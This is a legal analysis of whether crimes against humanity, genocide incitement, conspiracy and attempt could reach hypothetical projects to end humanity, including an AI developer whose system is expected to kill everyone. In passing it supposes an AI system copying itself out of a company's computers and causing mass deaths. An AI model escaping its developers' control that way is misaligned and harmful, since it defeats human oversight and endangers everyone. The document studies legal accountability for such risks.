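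Luban thinks diversity is the wrong foundation, because it conflates differences between groups with differences between individuals and neglects the value people have apart from their groups. He starts instead from the idea that humans are political animals. We cannot live without organized societies, but those societies can turn on us. He calls crimes against humanity "politics gone cancerous", in which a state or similar organization attacks people under its control because of the group they belong to. Everyone has an interest in suppressing such crimes because everyone lives under some political power and has neighbours from other groups.

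On Luban's account, a government that tortures a few families from one village may be a clearer example of a crime against humanity than a private sect that kills the whole world, because the government has perverted the power that was supposed to protect those families. Luban also accepts that an act can harm the interests of all humankind without injuring humanness in the relevant sense, and gives grave environmental destruction as a possible example. His account explains why it matters in law who was behind an attack, which Arendt's emphasis on diversity does not. But the interest he describes is one that individuals share in not being murdered, which a plan to kill everyone would obviously violate.

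Neither theory can replace the elements of the crime in a trial. Project A meets the requirements of murder and extermination if its group counts as an organization with the necessary policy. Project B probably doesn't meet them unless its leaders targeted people as well as being virtually certain that people would die. The same test of intent applies to each minister in Project D, although a government that knowingly exposes its own citizens to extermination is much closer to the danger Luban had in mind. Project C falls outside Article 7 as long as its members don't coerce people or trick them into sterilization.

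## Whether a private company can supply the policy behind an attack

A private company can probably count as an organization under the law on crimes against humanity, because ICC judges have interpreted the term broadly. It is much harder to show that the company has the required kind of policy. Article 7(2)(a) of the Rome Statute requires an attack on civilians to follow or further "a State or organizational policy to commit such attack", and a decision to build a dangerous product is not obviously a decision to attack anyone.

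### Why states wanted a policy element

At the 1998 Rome conference, delegates disagreed about whether an attack had to be both widespread and systematic. Many thought either should be enough, but others feared that an ordinary crime wave would then qualify because it was widespread. States adopted a compromise proposed by Canada, which kept the phrase "widespread or systematic" but required every attack to involve multiple acts and a policy.

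If robbers, jealous husbands and drunks commit 20,000 murders in one country in a year, the killing is widespread and nearly all the victims are civilians, but there is no attack in the legal sense because nobody has organized it. If the president tells the police to shoot suspected drug dealers and they kill 2,000 people, there is a policy, despite the lower death toll.

Judges can infer the policy from preparations, or from attacks that repeatedly follow the same sequence, even if nobody wrote it down or formally adopted it. But under the *Elements of Crimes*, the state or organization must "actively promote or encourage" the attack, so knowing about it is not enough.

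### The Yugoslavia tribunal's opposite view

The ICTY's statute did not mention a policy, and in 2002 its appeals chamber held in the Kunarac case that customary law did not require one either. Kunarac and two other men had raped and enslaved women and girls in Foča, in eastern Bosnia. The judges accepted that evidence of a plan could help show that an attack was systematic or directed against civilians, but said prosecutors could prove those things in other ways. They relied mainly on earlier authorities listed in a long footnote, but Schabas and others have argued that several of these do not support the holding.

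The ruling does not help a prosecutor at the ICC, where judges must apply Article 7 as states wrote it, but it can matter in national courts. Canada's Supreme Court followed it in 2005 in the case of Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician whom Canada wanted to deport over a speech against the Tutsi, though the judges added that customary law might later require a policy. Germany's code of international crimes requires a widespread or systematic attack and does not mention a policy. A German prosecutor with Project A's file might therefore not have to prove a policy, unless the judges read the Rome Statute's requirement into German law.

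### The Kenya decision of 2010

The ICC first had to decide in earnest what counts as an organization when its prosecutor wanted to investigate the violence that followed Kenya's presidential election of December 2007. More than 1,100 people died within about two months, and some 350,000 fled their homes. There was no rebel army, and many of the attackers were young men and gang members. The prosecutor believed that politicians, businessmen and local leaders had organized and paid for much of the violence.

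On 31 March 2010 two of the three pre-trial judges, Ekaterina Trendafilova and Cuno Tarfusser, authorized the investigation. They rejected the argument that only state-like bodies can be organizations under Article 7, and asked instead whether a group "has the capability to perform acts which infringe on basic human values". They reasoned that states would not have added the word "organizational" after "State" if they had wanted to exclude private groups.

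Taken literally, this test excludes almost nobody, since one person with a knife can infringe basic human values. The majority's list of relevant considerations is more useful. Under it, judges should consider whether the group has a hierarchy, has the means to carry out a widespread or systematic attack, controls territory, has crime against civilians as a main purpose, has expressed an intention to attack civilians, and belongs to a larger group with some of these features. None of these is essential.

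Judge Hans-Peter Kaul, who had led Germany's delegation at the Rome conference, dissented. He thought that by placing "State" and "organizational" side by side, the drafters had shown that an organization must share some characteristics of a state. Its members should act for a common purpose over a long period, within a hierarchy that has a policy-making level. It should be able to impose its policy on them, punish those who disobey, and attack civilians on a large scale. Kaul excluded mobs and criminal gangs, even if they commit many serious and organized crimes. In his view, cruelty and large numbers of victims do not by themselves make a crime international. He also feared that a court that took on gang violence would intrude on national courts and soon have more cases than it could handle.

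In 2012 the majority applied its approach to the Mungiki, a large Kenyan criminal gang with a strict hierarchy, and accepted the gang as an organization. Kaul dissented again. None of the Kenyan cases ended in a conviction. Nation.Africa's *Why Paul Mackenzie and others are being charged with crimes against humanity* reports that they stopped for lack of evidence, which ICC prosecutors blamed on state interference and the loss of key witnesses.

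### Katanga and the case for a narrower reading

ICC trial judges gave a more workable definition of an organization in March 2014, when they convicted Germain Katanga of helping a Congolese militia attack the village of Bogoro in 2003. They held that an organization needs enough resources and capacity to bring about the attack, and structures or mechanisms efficient enough to coordinate it, but does not have to resemble a state. They expressly said that a private group that sets out to attack civilians could qualify. Katanga and the prosecution both dropped their appeals that June, so the appeals chamber did not review the definition in his case.

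A large company would pass the Katanga test more easily than most militias. It has a board that makes decisions, managers who carry them out, and money to fund both. It might even meet most of Kaul's criteria, since it lasts for years and can dismiss employees who disobey. It may not meet the requirement of having the means to attack civilians on a large scale, since an AI developer might acquire those means only when its system began to work.

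Bassiouni, who chaired the drafting committee at Rome, would have objected. He argued that "organizational" referred to bodies within a state, such as the Gestapo and the SS, and that otherwise prosecutors could charge the mafia with crimes against humanity. He excluded even al-Qaeda. Schabas accepts some bodies outside the state, such as a rebel movement that governs territory, but he too wants them to be state-like. His main reason is that governments rarely prosecute their own officials, which is why international courts are needed, but seldom need encouragement to prosecute gangs and terrorists.

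The defence could add that the ICC must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, but a company is an organization in the ordinary sense of the word. Schabas's practical argument also assumes that the government is willing and able to act. That assumption is reasonable for a street gang, but less safe for a company whose AI systems the ministries, banks and police already depend on. On balance, the Katanga definition is the better reading of the text, and a prosecutor could expect ICC judges to start from it.

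### What the policy must be a policy to do

The words "to commit such attack" matter more to Project B than the word "organizational". The attack must be part of what the company has decided to do, but it need not be the company's ultimate goal.

Businesses have attacked civilians for profit. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to secure a monopoly on nutmeg. Crimes against humanity did not exist in law then, but today this would be a clear case of a company with a policy to attack civilians, because it chose the attack as the means to its commercial aim. It would meet even Kaul's requirement that the organization resemble a state, since the company's charter allowed it to wage war and govern territory.

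In other cases a company has joined an attack that somebody else planned. Bruno Tesch's firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS, and in 1946 a British military court convicted him of a war crime because he knew the SS was using it to kill people. If prosecutors brought such a case under Article 7, they would not need to show that the firm had its own policy, because the government had one.

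Project B resembles neither case. The company's policy is to build and run an AI system, and no government or army is using that system to attack anyone. The company's leaders expect the deaths but have not chosen them as a means.

A prosecutor could rely on the Lubanga appeal, in which a plan to build an army was enough because it was virtually certain to lead to the recruitment of children. The prosecutor would argue that if the company's plan is virtually certain to lead to mass death, then mass death is part of the plan. The defence would reply that the appeals judges were deciding when people who carry out a plan together share responsibility for a crime. Article 7(2)(a) separately specifies what the organization's policy must be, and under the *Elements*, the organization must promote or encourage the attack, not just accept that it will happen. The defence probably has the better argument,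 for much the same reason that it could deny that the attack was "directed against" civilians.

The result could change once people began to die. Suppose the system kills 40,000 people in its first fortnight, and the board votes to keep supplying it with electricity and computing power. The board's policy would then be to sustain a system it knows is killing civilians every day. The directors could still say they wanted only the system's other work. But judges can infer a policy from repeated conduct, and they would find it much easier to conclude that the company promoted an attack by keeping the system running than by launching it. A prosecutor should therefore examine the leaders' decisions after the launch as closely as those before it.

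In Project D a state is in charge, so it does not matter whether the company counts as an organization. If the state has the necessary policy, the company's executives can be guilty of acting in furtherance of it, whatever their own company's policy was. But the state's policy must still be to commit an attack. If the law that follows the vote requires the company to complete the system but does not mention the forecasts, Project D has the same weakness as Project B. If the law adopts the deaths of the population as the way to hand the country over to AI, it is a policy to attack civilians, even though a majority voted for it, and it is unusually easy to prove.

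### When a failure to act is a policy

Under a footnote in the *Elements*, a government's failure to stop someone else's attack can also count as a policy, but only in "exceptional circumstances". The failure must be deliberate and "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack", and judges may not infer a policy solely from the authorities' inaction.

Suppose the police learn where Project A's members keep their pathogen. There is a policy if ministers read the police report and order officers to stay away because they want the attack to succeed, but not if an overworked officer files the report and forgets it.

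ICC prosecutors tried this kind of argument in the Kenyan cases. They alleged that the police had deliberately let the Mungiki carry out attacks in Nakuru and Naivasha, and they charged the police commissioner, Mohammed Hussein Ali. In 2012 the pre-trial judges refused to send his case to trial because the evidence did not show that the police had taken part in the attacks through inaction.

A government that declines to regulate AI developers falls far short of this standard. It may want investment, doubt the forecasts or have a deadlocked parliament. Even a minister who believes that a company's system will probably kill everyone, and does nothing because a rival country would otherwise build it first, is not trying to encourage an attack. The minister's inaction may breach the state's other obligations, which would be a different kind of liability.

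### Aum Shinrikyo

The closest real precedent for Project A is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was heading for an apocalyptic war. Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained chemists and engineers. By 1994 it had organized itself into "ministries" like a government. It built a plant intended to produce the nerve agent sarin by the tonne. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against the sect. In March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains. The two attacks killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

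Japanese prosecutors charged those responsible with murder and attempted murder. The courts sentenced thirteen members, including Asahara, to death, and the government executed them all in July 2018. The ICC did not exist at the time of the attacks, and Japan joined it only in 2007.

Aum was plainly an organization under the Katanga definition, because it had the money, the laboratory and the chain of command to plan and carry out several attacks. It also fits Kaul's criteria well, since it lasted for years, made policy at the top and killed followers who tried to leave. Kaul's criteria do not include territory, so a rich and disciplined sect can meet them. Bassiouni would presumably have excluded Aum along with al-Qaeda.

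The sect also had the right kind of policy, because its leaders had decided to gas subway passengers. The attack was apparently meant to disrupt a police raid that the leaders expected, but their decision counts as such a policy even though the deaths were a means to another end.

The case also supports Schabas's practical point. Japan was willing and able to prosecute, and a charge of crimes against humanity would have required prosecutors to prove a policy and an attack but would not have led to heavier sentences.

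Project A might have far fewer members than Aum. Under the Katanga definition, an organization needs only as much coordination as its attack requires, and a contagious pathogen may require very little. Five people with a laboratory and a division of labour could therefore qualify as an organization. One person could not, so a lone biologist who tried to kill everyone would be guilty of murder under national law but not of a crime against humanity at the ICC, however many people died. A biologist who directed a thousand AI agents would probably be in the same position, because the Katanga judges described a private organization as a group of persons.

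### The Shakahola starvation deaths

Paul Mackenzie led the Good News International Church in south-eastern Kenya. He and his followers settled in Shakahola forest, where he told them to fast until they died. Investigators found mass graves there in April 2023. The national human rights commission has documented 448 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Mackenzie, 30 Co-Accused Arrive At Mombasa High Court Ahead of Verdict* (2026).

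Three Kenyan courts convicted Mackenzie within six weeks in 2026, all under ordinary national law. On 19 October the High Court found him and 28 others guilty of murdering 190 children and one adult. The judge rejected the defence that the victims had fasted voluntarily (allAfrica's *Court Convicts All 29 Shakahola Accused of Murder* (2026)). On 26 November a magistrate convicted him of radicalization, organized criminal activity and terrorism offences (allAfrica's *Mackenzie, Spouse, Second-in-Command Convicted On All Five Counts in Shakahola Terrorism Case* (2026)). The next day another magistrate convicted him of the manslaughter of 123 adults. He was already serving a 200-year sentence (allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026)).

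In June 2023 Kithure Kindiki, then Kenya's interior minister, said that the state intended to charge the suspects with crimes against humanity, but prosecutors brought the Shakahola cases under ordinary Kenyan law, according to Nation.Africa. The courts' findings suggest that a charge of crimes against humanity could have met both parts of the policy element. According to Imray (2026), in *What to know about Kenya's starvation cult after its leader is convicted*, the High Court judge found that Mackenzie, his helpers and his guards had used the church's hierarchy to enforce "deadly fasting". The magistrate in the manslaughter case found that Mackenzie had directed the order in which people were to die. A church that could organize more than 400 deaths over about two years had enough structure and coordination to meet the Katanga definition. Its policy was also to bring about deaths, not to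 pursue another aim that happened to cause them. Mackenzie's belief that his followers would go to heaven was a motive and would not change that.

Kaul might have hesitated because the church, although it could impose its rules on members and punish them, had shown no ability to attack anyone who had not joined it. But nothing in Article 7 requires the victims to be outsiders, and the children had not chosen to join.

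Kenyan prosecutors are now trying to prove this in a later case. A further 52 people died in 2025 at Kwa Bi Nzaro, less than 30 kilometres from Shakahola. Prosecutors have charged Mackenzie and five others with 23 counts of murder as a crime against humanity, one for each of 23 children. Nation.Africa's *Prosecution slaps Mackenzie, Temba with crimes against humanity charges* reports that the charge sheet alleges an "organisational policy" of the church and an attack on its own members. All six deny the charges. Mackenzie was in a maximum-security prison when the children died, so prosecutors have to show that his teachings and instructions still governed the group's actions. allAfrica's *Kwa Binzaro Trial* (2026) reports that witnesses in a parallel case before a magistrate described followers who gave up school and medical treatment and fasted for long periods. Such evidence could help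 show that the deaths followed a shared policy.

The prosecutors have charged 23 ordinary murders in the alternative, so the judges can still convict if they decide that a church is not an organization in the required sense. A prosecutor with Project A's file should do the same if the case comes before a national court, because murder requires no proof of a policy. The more serious charge may not lead to a longer sentence. Nation.Africa quotes the president of Kenya's bar association, who says that the penalties are largely similar, and notes that terms under the Rome Statute normally stop at 30 years, with life imprisonment in exceptional cases.

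### The draft convention on crimes against humanity

States are now negotiating a treaty that could change the definition of crimes against humanity. Genocide, torture and apartheid each have their own treaty, but no treaty is devoted to crimes against humanity as a whole. *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) traces the project from an academic initiative in 2008 to a draft of 15 articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2019. The draft would require states to prevent and punish these crimes and to cooperate in doing so. It made no progress for five years, until the General Assembly agreed to hold formal negotiations in Resolution 79/122 of December 2024.

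A preparatory committee began work in 2026 and will meet again before the negotiating conference, which states plan to conclude in 2029. More than 80 states spoke in a debate on the treaty in October 2026. The committee also decided to open the conference to organizations without consultative status at the United Nations, including universities and the private sector. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), a human rights organization, welcomed this decision in *ICJ and Partners Call for Inclusive Civil Society Participation in Negotiations* (2026). AI companies could therefore ask to take part in negotiating a treaty that might apply to them.

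The 2019 draft copies the Rome Statute's definition almost word for word, including the policy element. *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (Lord, McInnes and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 amendments that states have since proposed to the draft, two of which would name disability as a protected category. Human Rights Watch's *Support Builds to Protect Children from Crimes Against Humanity* (2026) reports growing support for covering crimes against children, and in earlier debates some states asked for the treaty to include the slave trade and gender apartheid. Changes like these would protect more people or add to the list of acts, but they would not alter who can have a policy or what that policy must aim to do.

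There is also a good reason to leave the definition alone. If the new treaty and the Rome Statute defined the same crime differently, a state that belonged to both would have to apply two tests to the same facts. The draft partly addresses this by allowing national law to go further than the treaty, so a parliament could drop the policy element without waiting for 2029.

The draft clause on companies would make more difference to Project B. The ICC can try only human beings, but draft Article 6(8) would require states to establish the liability of "legal persons", which include companies. States could choose criminal, civil or administrative liability, so a court might fine a company or order it to pay compensation. The duty is weak, because it is subject to each state's national law and applies only "where appropriate". The clause also leaves the definition of the crime unchanged, so a court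 could hold Project B's company liable for a crime against humanity only if the company, or a state behind it, had a policy to attack civilians.

Project C's movement is organized enough to have such a policy, and it openly aims to end humanity. But it pursues that goal through persuasion and payment, neither of which is an attack. If its leaders decided to sterilize people by force or deception across many clinics, that decision would be the policy that Article 7 requires.

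## What can be charged before anyone has died

Criminal law can affect the people behind a project to end humanity only if they fail or the police reach them first, because success would leave no court, prosecutor or witness. To convict them before anyone has died, a prosecutor must charge an inchoate crime, one that is complete before the harm happens, such as attempt, conspiracy or incitement. International law has all three for genocide, but genocide probably doesn't cover Project A. For crimes against humanity, which fit Project A much better, the Rome Statute has only attempt. Ordinary national law often applies earlier, though it helps less against a company like Project B's.

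### Expected punishment when success leaves no court

Suppose a man plans to poison a hundred guests at a hotel, and a conviction would carry 30 years in prison. The police have a 20 per cent chance of stopping him in time and, if they do, a 90 per cent chance of securing a conviction. His expected punishment from being stopped is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 × 30, or 5.4 years. If he succeeds, they have a 60 per cent chance of securing a conviction, which adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 30, or 14.4 years, for a total of 19.8 years.

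If Project A's members face the same chances of being stopped and convicted, their expected punishment is only 5.4 years, because success adds no punishment. If both the poisoner and Project A's members get better at hiding, so that the chance of being stopped falls to 5 per cent, the poisoner's expected punishment falls only slightly, to about 18.5 years, because the police can still investigate the deaths. Project A's falls to 1.35 years.

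The figures are invented, but they show why longer sentences would achieve little. Doubling the sentence to 60 years would raise Project A's figure from 1.35 years to 2.7, on the doubtful assumption that its members would live to serve it. Restoring the 20 per cent chance of being stopped would instead raise it to 5.4. People who intend to die along with everyone else also have little reason to fear prison. For them, an early offence matters mostly because it allows the police to search the laboratory and make arrests. The threat of punishment is more likely to deter the people they depend on, such as a supplier, donor or technician who expects the project to fail and wants to avoid prison.

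### Which early offences exist

The Genocide Convention covers prevention as well as punishment, and its Article III makes conspiracy, direct and public incitement, and attempt punishable alongside genocide itself. States copied that list into the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals but not into the Rome Statute.

| | Genocide Convention | Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
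| Conspiracy | Genocide | Genocide | No such offence |
| Direct and public incitement | Genocide | Genocide | Genocide |
| Attempt | Genocide | Genocide | Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes |
| Planning | Not listed | Any crime, if it was then carried out | Not listed as a separate offence |

Planning is the least useful charge against a group that has spent two years preparing, though it sounds like the obvious one. The two tribunals' statutes covered anyone who "planned" a crime, but in the Akayesu case the Rwanda tribunal held that a planner is liable only if somebody then commits the crime. The charge could therefore be used to convict the organizers of a massacre only after it had happened.

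### Conspiracy to commit genocide

Conspiracy can be charged earliest, because the agreement is itself the crime, even if nobody has bought a weapon. The Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges defined it as "a resolution to act on which at least two people agreed" in order to commit genocide, according to *UN Appeals Court Rules Out Genocide Conspiracy in 'Media Case'* (2007). But the conspirators must share the specific intent that genocide requires, so Project A's members could again answer that they have not targeted any protected group as such.

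Without a written plan, conspiracy is difficult to prove. The Media case concerned three men behind a Rwandan radio station and a newspaper that had spread hatred of the Tutsi. The trial judges inferred a conspiracy to commit genocide from the way the men and their organizations had worked together. In 2007 the appeals judges reversed that finding because the facts had another reasonable explanation, that the men might have cooperated to promote an ideology of ethnic hatred without agreeing on extermination. A prosecutor who could prove only that several AI researchers attended the same meetings and praised the same essays would have a far weaker case than the Media prosecutors had.

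Conspiracy also requires an agreement between at least two human beings, so a lone biologist does not commit it by instructing a thousand AI agents.

The ICC cannot charge anyone with conspiracy. Many legal systems outside the English-speaking world are reluctant to punish a bare agreement, and delegates at Rome settled on a compromise. Article 25(3)(d) covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, but only once the group has committed or attempted the crime. National parliaments can go further. Canada's Crimes Against Humanity and War Crimes Act makes it an offence to conspire to commit genocide, a crime against humanity or a war crime. A Canadian prosecutor with jurisdiction could therefore charge Project A's members with conspiracy to commit extermination, without having to prove that they targeted a protected group.

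### Where preparation becomes attempt

Under Article 25(3)(f) of the Rome Statute, a person attempts a crime by taking action that "commences its execution by means of a substantial step", if the crime then fails for reasons the person did not intend. The wording combines the French requirement that execution of the crime has begun with the "substantial step" test of the Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute. The Code requires the step to strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose, and gives examples such as lying in wait for the victim.

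The two approaches can lead to different results. In the 1990s a teacher found Gary Geddes in the lavatory block of an English school where he had no reason to be. He ran off, leaving a bag that contained a knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1996 because English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and he had not yet approached any pupil. Under the Model Penal Code he would probably have been guilty, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason to be there with that bag.

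If Project A's members train an AI system to design a lethal virus, this is preparation under the English test. Under the Model Penal Code, training a system with no plausible use except mass killing might already be a substantial step. Making the virus is a stronger case, and testing whether it survives in a particular airport's ventilation system is stronger still. Once a member opens the container in a crowded terminal, the act is an attempt under any of these rules, even if the virus is too weak to infect anyone. ICC judges have had few chances to decide where the Rome Statute falls between the two approaches. Since they must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, a careful prosecutor would want evidence that the release had begun or was about to begin.

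If an AI system acts on its own, the decisive human step might come much earlier than the public launch. Suppose Project B's leaders expect their system to copy itself out of the company's computers as soon as it is capable enough. They have nothing left to do after they start the training run, so a prosecutor could argue that execution of the crime begins there. If the system could harm people only after the company connected it to outside networks, training and testing would normally be preparation. Testing may even help the defence, because a company that is still checking whether its system is safe may not have decided to release it.

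In 2008 the ICC's pre-trial judges in the Katanga case said that an attempt requires the same state of mind as the completed crime. The company leader who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, and otherwise expects no deaths, therefore does not attempt extermination by launching the system. The leader who puts the chance at 99 per cent might, if the launch counted as an attack directed against civilians.

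Charging attempted crimes against humanity is also difficult when nobody has died, because Article 7 requires an attack made up of multiple murders or other listed acts. In 2021 the ICC convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, of attempted murder as a crime against humanity. But his fighters had killed many other people in the same attacks on camps for displaced people. If police seize Project A's virus at the airport, nobody has been murdered, so on a strict reading there is no attack for an attempted murder to be part of. A prosecutor could reply that an attempt by definition lacks some elements of the completed crime, and that the attack is one of them. That argument seems reasonable, but no ICC conviction appears to rest on it.

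A charge of attempted genocide avoids this difficulty, because releasing a virus that could kill an entire people need not be part of a wider attack. The charge still requires intent to destroy a protected group, and the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals never convicted anyone of attempted genocide.

Under the Rome Statute, someone who abandons the effort or prevents the crime cannot be punished for the attempt if they "completely and voluntarily" gave up the criminal purpose. A member of Project A who destroys the virus the night before its release could benefit from this rule, but one who postpones the release because police are guarding the airport could not. Since nobody can punish this crime once it succeeds, an incentive to withdraw at the last moment may be more useful than a few extra years on the sentence.

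### From Streicher to the Rwandan Media case

Anand (2024) notes in *Of Code and Consequence* that international law makes public incitement a crime only for genocide. The crime is complete as soon as someone publicly calls for genocide, even if nobody acts on it.

The law developed from cases in which the killing had already happened. Julius Streicher repeatedly published calls for the extermination of the Jews in his violently antisemitic newspaper, *Der Stürmer*. He had lost his party post in 1940 and took no direct part in the killing. The Nuremberg judges convicted him of crimes against humanity because he kept calling for murder when he knew that Jews were being killed in the east, and the Allies hanged him in 1946. The judges acquitted Hans Fritzsche, a radio commentator whose broadcasts were antisemitic but had not urged people to persecute or exterminate Jews.

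*The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses* (2007) points out that neither man was charged with inciting genocide, which was not yet a crime in international law. Gordon, in *The Law of Incitement*, thinks these judgments nevertheless laid the groundwork for that crime. They are weak precedents for arresting someone before any deaths, because Streicher's crime was persecution and depended on a campaign of murder already under way.

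The Rwanda tribunal had to apply the new crime of incitement to broadcasters. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer and politician, had helped found the radio station RTLM. Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of incitement, among other crimes. The presiding judge, Navanethem Pillay, said Nahimana had caused thousands of deaths without a firearm (*UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses*, 2007). Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian-Italian journalist at RTLM, had pleaded guilty to incitement in 2000 and received twelve years in prison.

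Parts of the trial judgment seemed to treat hate speech as incitement to genocide in itself. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2006), a legal organization, warned the appeals judges about this in a brief. In November 2007, the appeals judges distinguished the two more clearly. Incitement is direct only if it is an appeal to commit one of the genocidal acts, and a vague or indirect suggestion is not enough. Judges may consider how the intended audience would have understood the words, so a coded appeal can qualify. The speaker must also have genocidal intent.

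The appeals judges then applied this test to RTLM's broadcasts. They accepted that broadcasts between January and 6 April 1994, the day the president's plane was shot down and the genocide began, had stirred up ethnic hatred, but did not find that they had directly called for genocide. Some later broadcasts did directly call for it. In June, for instance, a presenter told listeners to recognize the enemy by height and appearance, and to look at a person's small nose "and then break it". Nahimana remained guilty of incitement because he had failed to stop such broadcasts, and Ngeze because of articles he had published in 1994. The judges overturned Barayagwiza's conviction for incitement. The sentences for their remaining crimes were 30 years for Nahimana, 32 for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze, according to the International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan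 Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*.

Context can turn a euphemism into a direct appeal. In November 1992, about seventeen months before the Rwandan genocide, Léon Mugesera told a crowd that Tutsi would go back to Ethiopia by way of the Nyabarongo river. Boats could not make that journey, and killers had thrown Tutsi bodies into the river during earlier massacres. Canada's Supreme Court accepted in 2005 that his speech had incited genocide. If Project A's followers all knew that "handover day" meant the day for releasing the virus, a speech urging them to prepare for handover day could also be a direct appeal.

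The incitement must also be public. In 2010 the Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges reversed incitement findings against Callixte Kalimanzira, a senior official, that were based on what he had said to small groups at roadblocks. An invitation-only chat among forty members of Project A would probably not be public either, so conspiracy would be the better charge.

### Incitement in The Gambia v. Myanmar

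The ICJ considered incitement at paragraphs 489 to 506 of its 2026 judgment, with Pillay on the bench as a judge appointed for the case. By fourteen votes to one, it held that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. At least eight of the nine judges who found that Myanmar had committed genocide therefore rejected the incitement claim.

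The judges still found evidence of genocidal intent in Myanmar's state policies and hate speech, which had "portrayed the Rohingya both as subhuman and as a violent threat" (quoted in deHahn). They also found that Myanmar had failed in its duty to prevent genocide by not restraining the civilians who joined the attacks. A state can therefore help create a climate for genocide, and let civilians take part in it, without having incited them in the legal sense.

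Some of the evidence came close to a direct appeal. According to The Quint, The Gambia's lawyers cited a 2017 Facebook video in which soldiers called the Rohingya animals and urged others to take up swords or sticks against them. The ICJ voted on the claim as a whole, so its decision doesn't mean that such a video can never be incitement. Still, the court did not infer incitement from the pattern of hatred, even though it was willing to infer genocide from conduct.

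### Arguing in public for AI succession

A lecture or article arguing that AI should succeed humanity is public, but under these cases it is almost certainly not incitement to genocide. Sutton says that succession is inevitable, but he does not ask anyone to kill. Shiller comes closer because he recommends an action, engineering human extinction. But he rules out force, so he is not urging anyone to commit the acts in the Convention. Neither has called for destroying a protected group.

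A manifesto telling readers to release a virus on 1 May and leave nobody alive would meet the requirement that incitement be direct and public. It could still fall outside incitement to genocide, the only international crime of incitement, because humanity is arguably not a protected group. If the manifesto told readers to begin by killing all Icelanders, who are a protected national group, its author could be guilty as soon as it appeared online.

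It would be hard to widen the offence to cover arguments for succession without also covering novelists, philosophers who discuss whether extinction would be bad, and researchers who predict disaster to prevent it. The appeals judges distinguished spreading an idea from calling for a killing, and that is a sensible limit for the offence.

Anand is concerned that AI-driven platforms could amplify calls for genocide because they rank posts by how much attention they attract. Someone who writes such a post can be guilty however the platform ranks it. The platform's directors would need to have genocidal intent themselves, and wanting more advertising revenue doesn't count as genocidal intent.

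### Ordinary crimes that apply earlier

For Project A, a national prosecutor would usually have simpler charges. In England, two people who agree to kill have committed conspiracy to murder, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and the victims' nationality or religion is irrelevant. Publishing the manifesto could be soliciting murder. English courts have applied that offence to calls to kill whole categories of people, as in 2003, when a jury convicted the preacher Abdullah el-Faisal of soliciting the murder of Jews, Hindus and Americans. The United States gives speakers more protection. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish advocacy of crime only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

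Weapons offences can apply even to a person acting alone. Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974 makes it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment, to develop or possess a biological agent of a type and in a quantity that have no peaceful justification. The police could act before the agent was released, and would not have to prove a plan to kill everyone. Japan had no specific law against making sarin when Aum Shinrikyo built its sarin plant. Prosecutors charged those responsible for the plant with preparing for murder, which carried a maximum sentence of two years, and parliament passed a sarin law only after the Tokyo attack.

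Terrorism laws apply at an even earlier stage, but they may not cover a group that wants to end humanity. Britain punishes any conduct in preparation for terrorism, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Unless an action involves firearms or explosives, however, it generally counts as terrorism only if it is designed to influence a government or intimidate the public. Project A's members have an ideological cause, but their lawyers could argue that secretly releasing a virus is not terrorism because it is meant to kill the public rather than intimidate it. A prosecutor could avoid that argument by charging conspiracy to murder.

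Project B is harder to prosecute in national courts too. General-purpose AI systems are not biological or chemical weapons, so buying chips and training a model do not fall under laws like the 1974 Act. Under English law, conspiracy requires that the agreed plan, if carried out as intended, would "necessarily" involve a crime. The leader who puts the chance of extinction at 99 per cent might be liable, but the one who puts it at 10 per cent would not. Many American states have an offence of reckless endangerment, which covers taking an unjustified risk with other people's lives, but the penalties are light for a risk to eight billion people. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour, the same broad class as minor theft. New York allows up to seven years in prison if the person showed depraved indifference to human life.

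Project C's movement commits none of these crimes as long as it relies on persuasion and payment, since agreeing to promote childlessness is not agreeing to commit an offence. If its leaders agreed to put a contraceptive in the water supply, English prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy to poison before anyone drank the water. In Project D, the same national laws might already cover some of what ministers had agreed to do, but the police and prosecutors who would have to enforce them work for the state running the project.

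## Which courts could try the case

A national court could probably try the people behind Project A before anyone died, because conspiracy to murder and possession of biological weapons are crimes in most countries. Project B would be harder to prosecute. Neither the United States nor China is a member of the ICC, but the court could probably try a developer based in either country. In most cases, it could do so only after people had died in a member state. Courts in the developer's own country could act sooner, but they may have no suitable charge.

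### How a case reaches the ICC

A member state can refer events to the ICC's prosecutor, or the prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' permission. Either way, Article 12(2) of the Rome Statute requires that the conduct occurred on a member state's territory or that the accused is a national of a member state. The United Nations Security Council can refer events that meet neither condition, as it did with Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011.

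The Security Council is unlikely to help against a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou, because the United States and China can each veto a referral to the ICC. China and Russia vetoed one in 2014, when other members wanted the court to investigate crimes in Syria. A government that wanted the ICC to try its own developer could accept the court's jurisdiction over particular events without becoming a member or needing the Council, though it could also arrest the developer itself.

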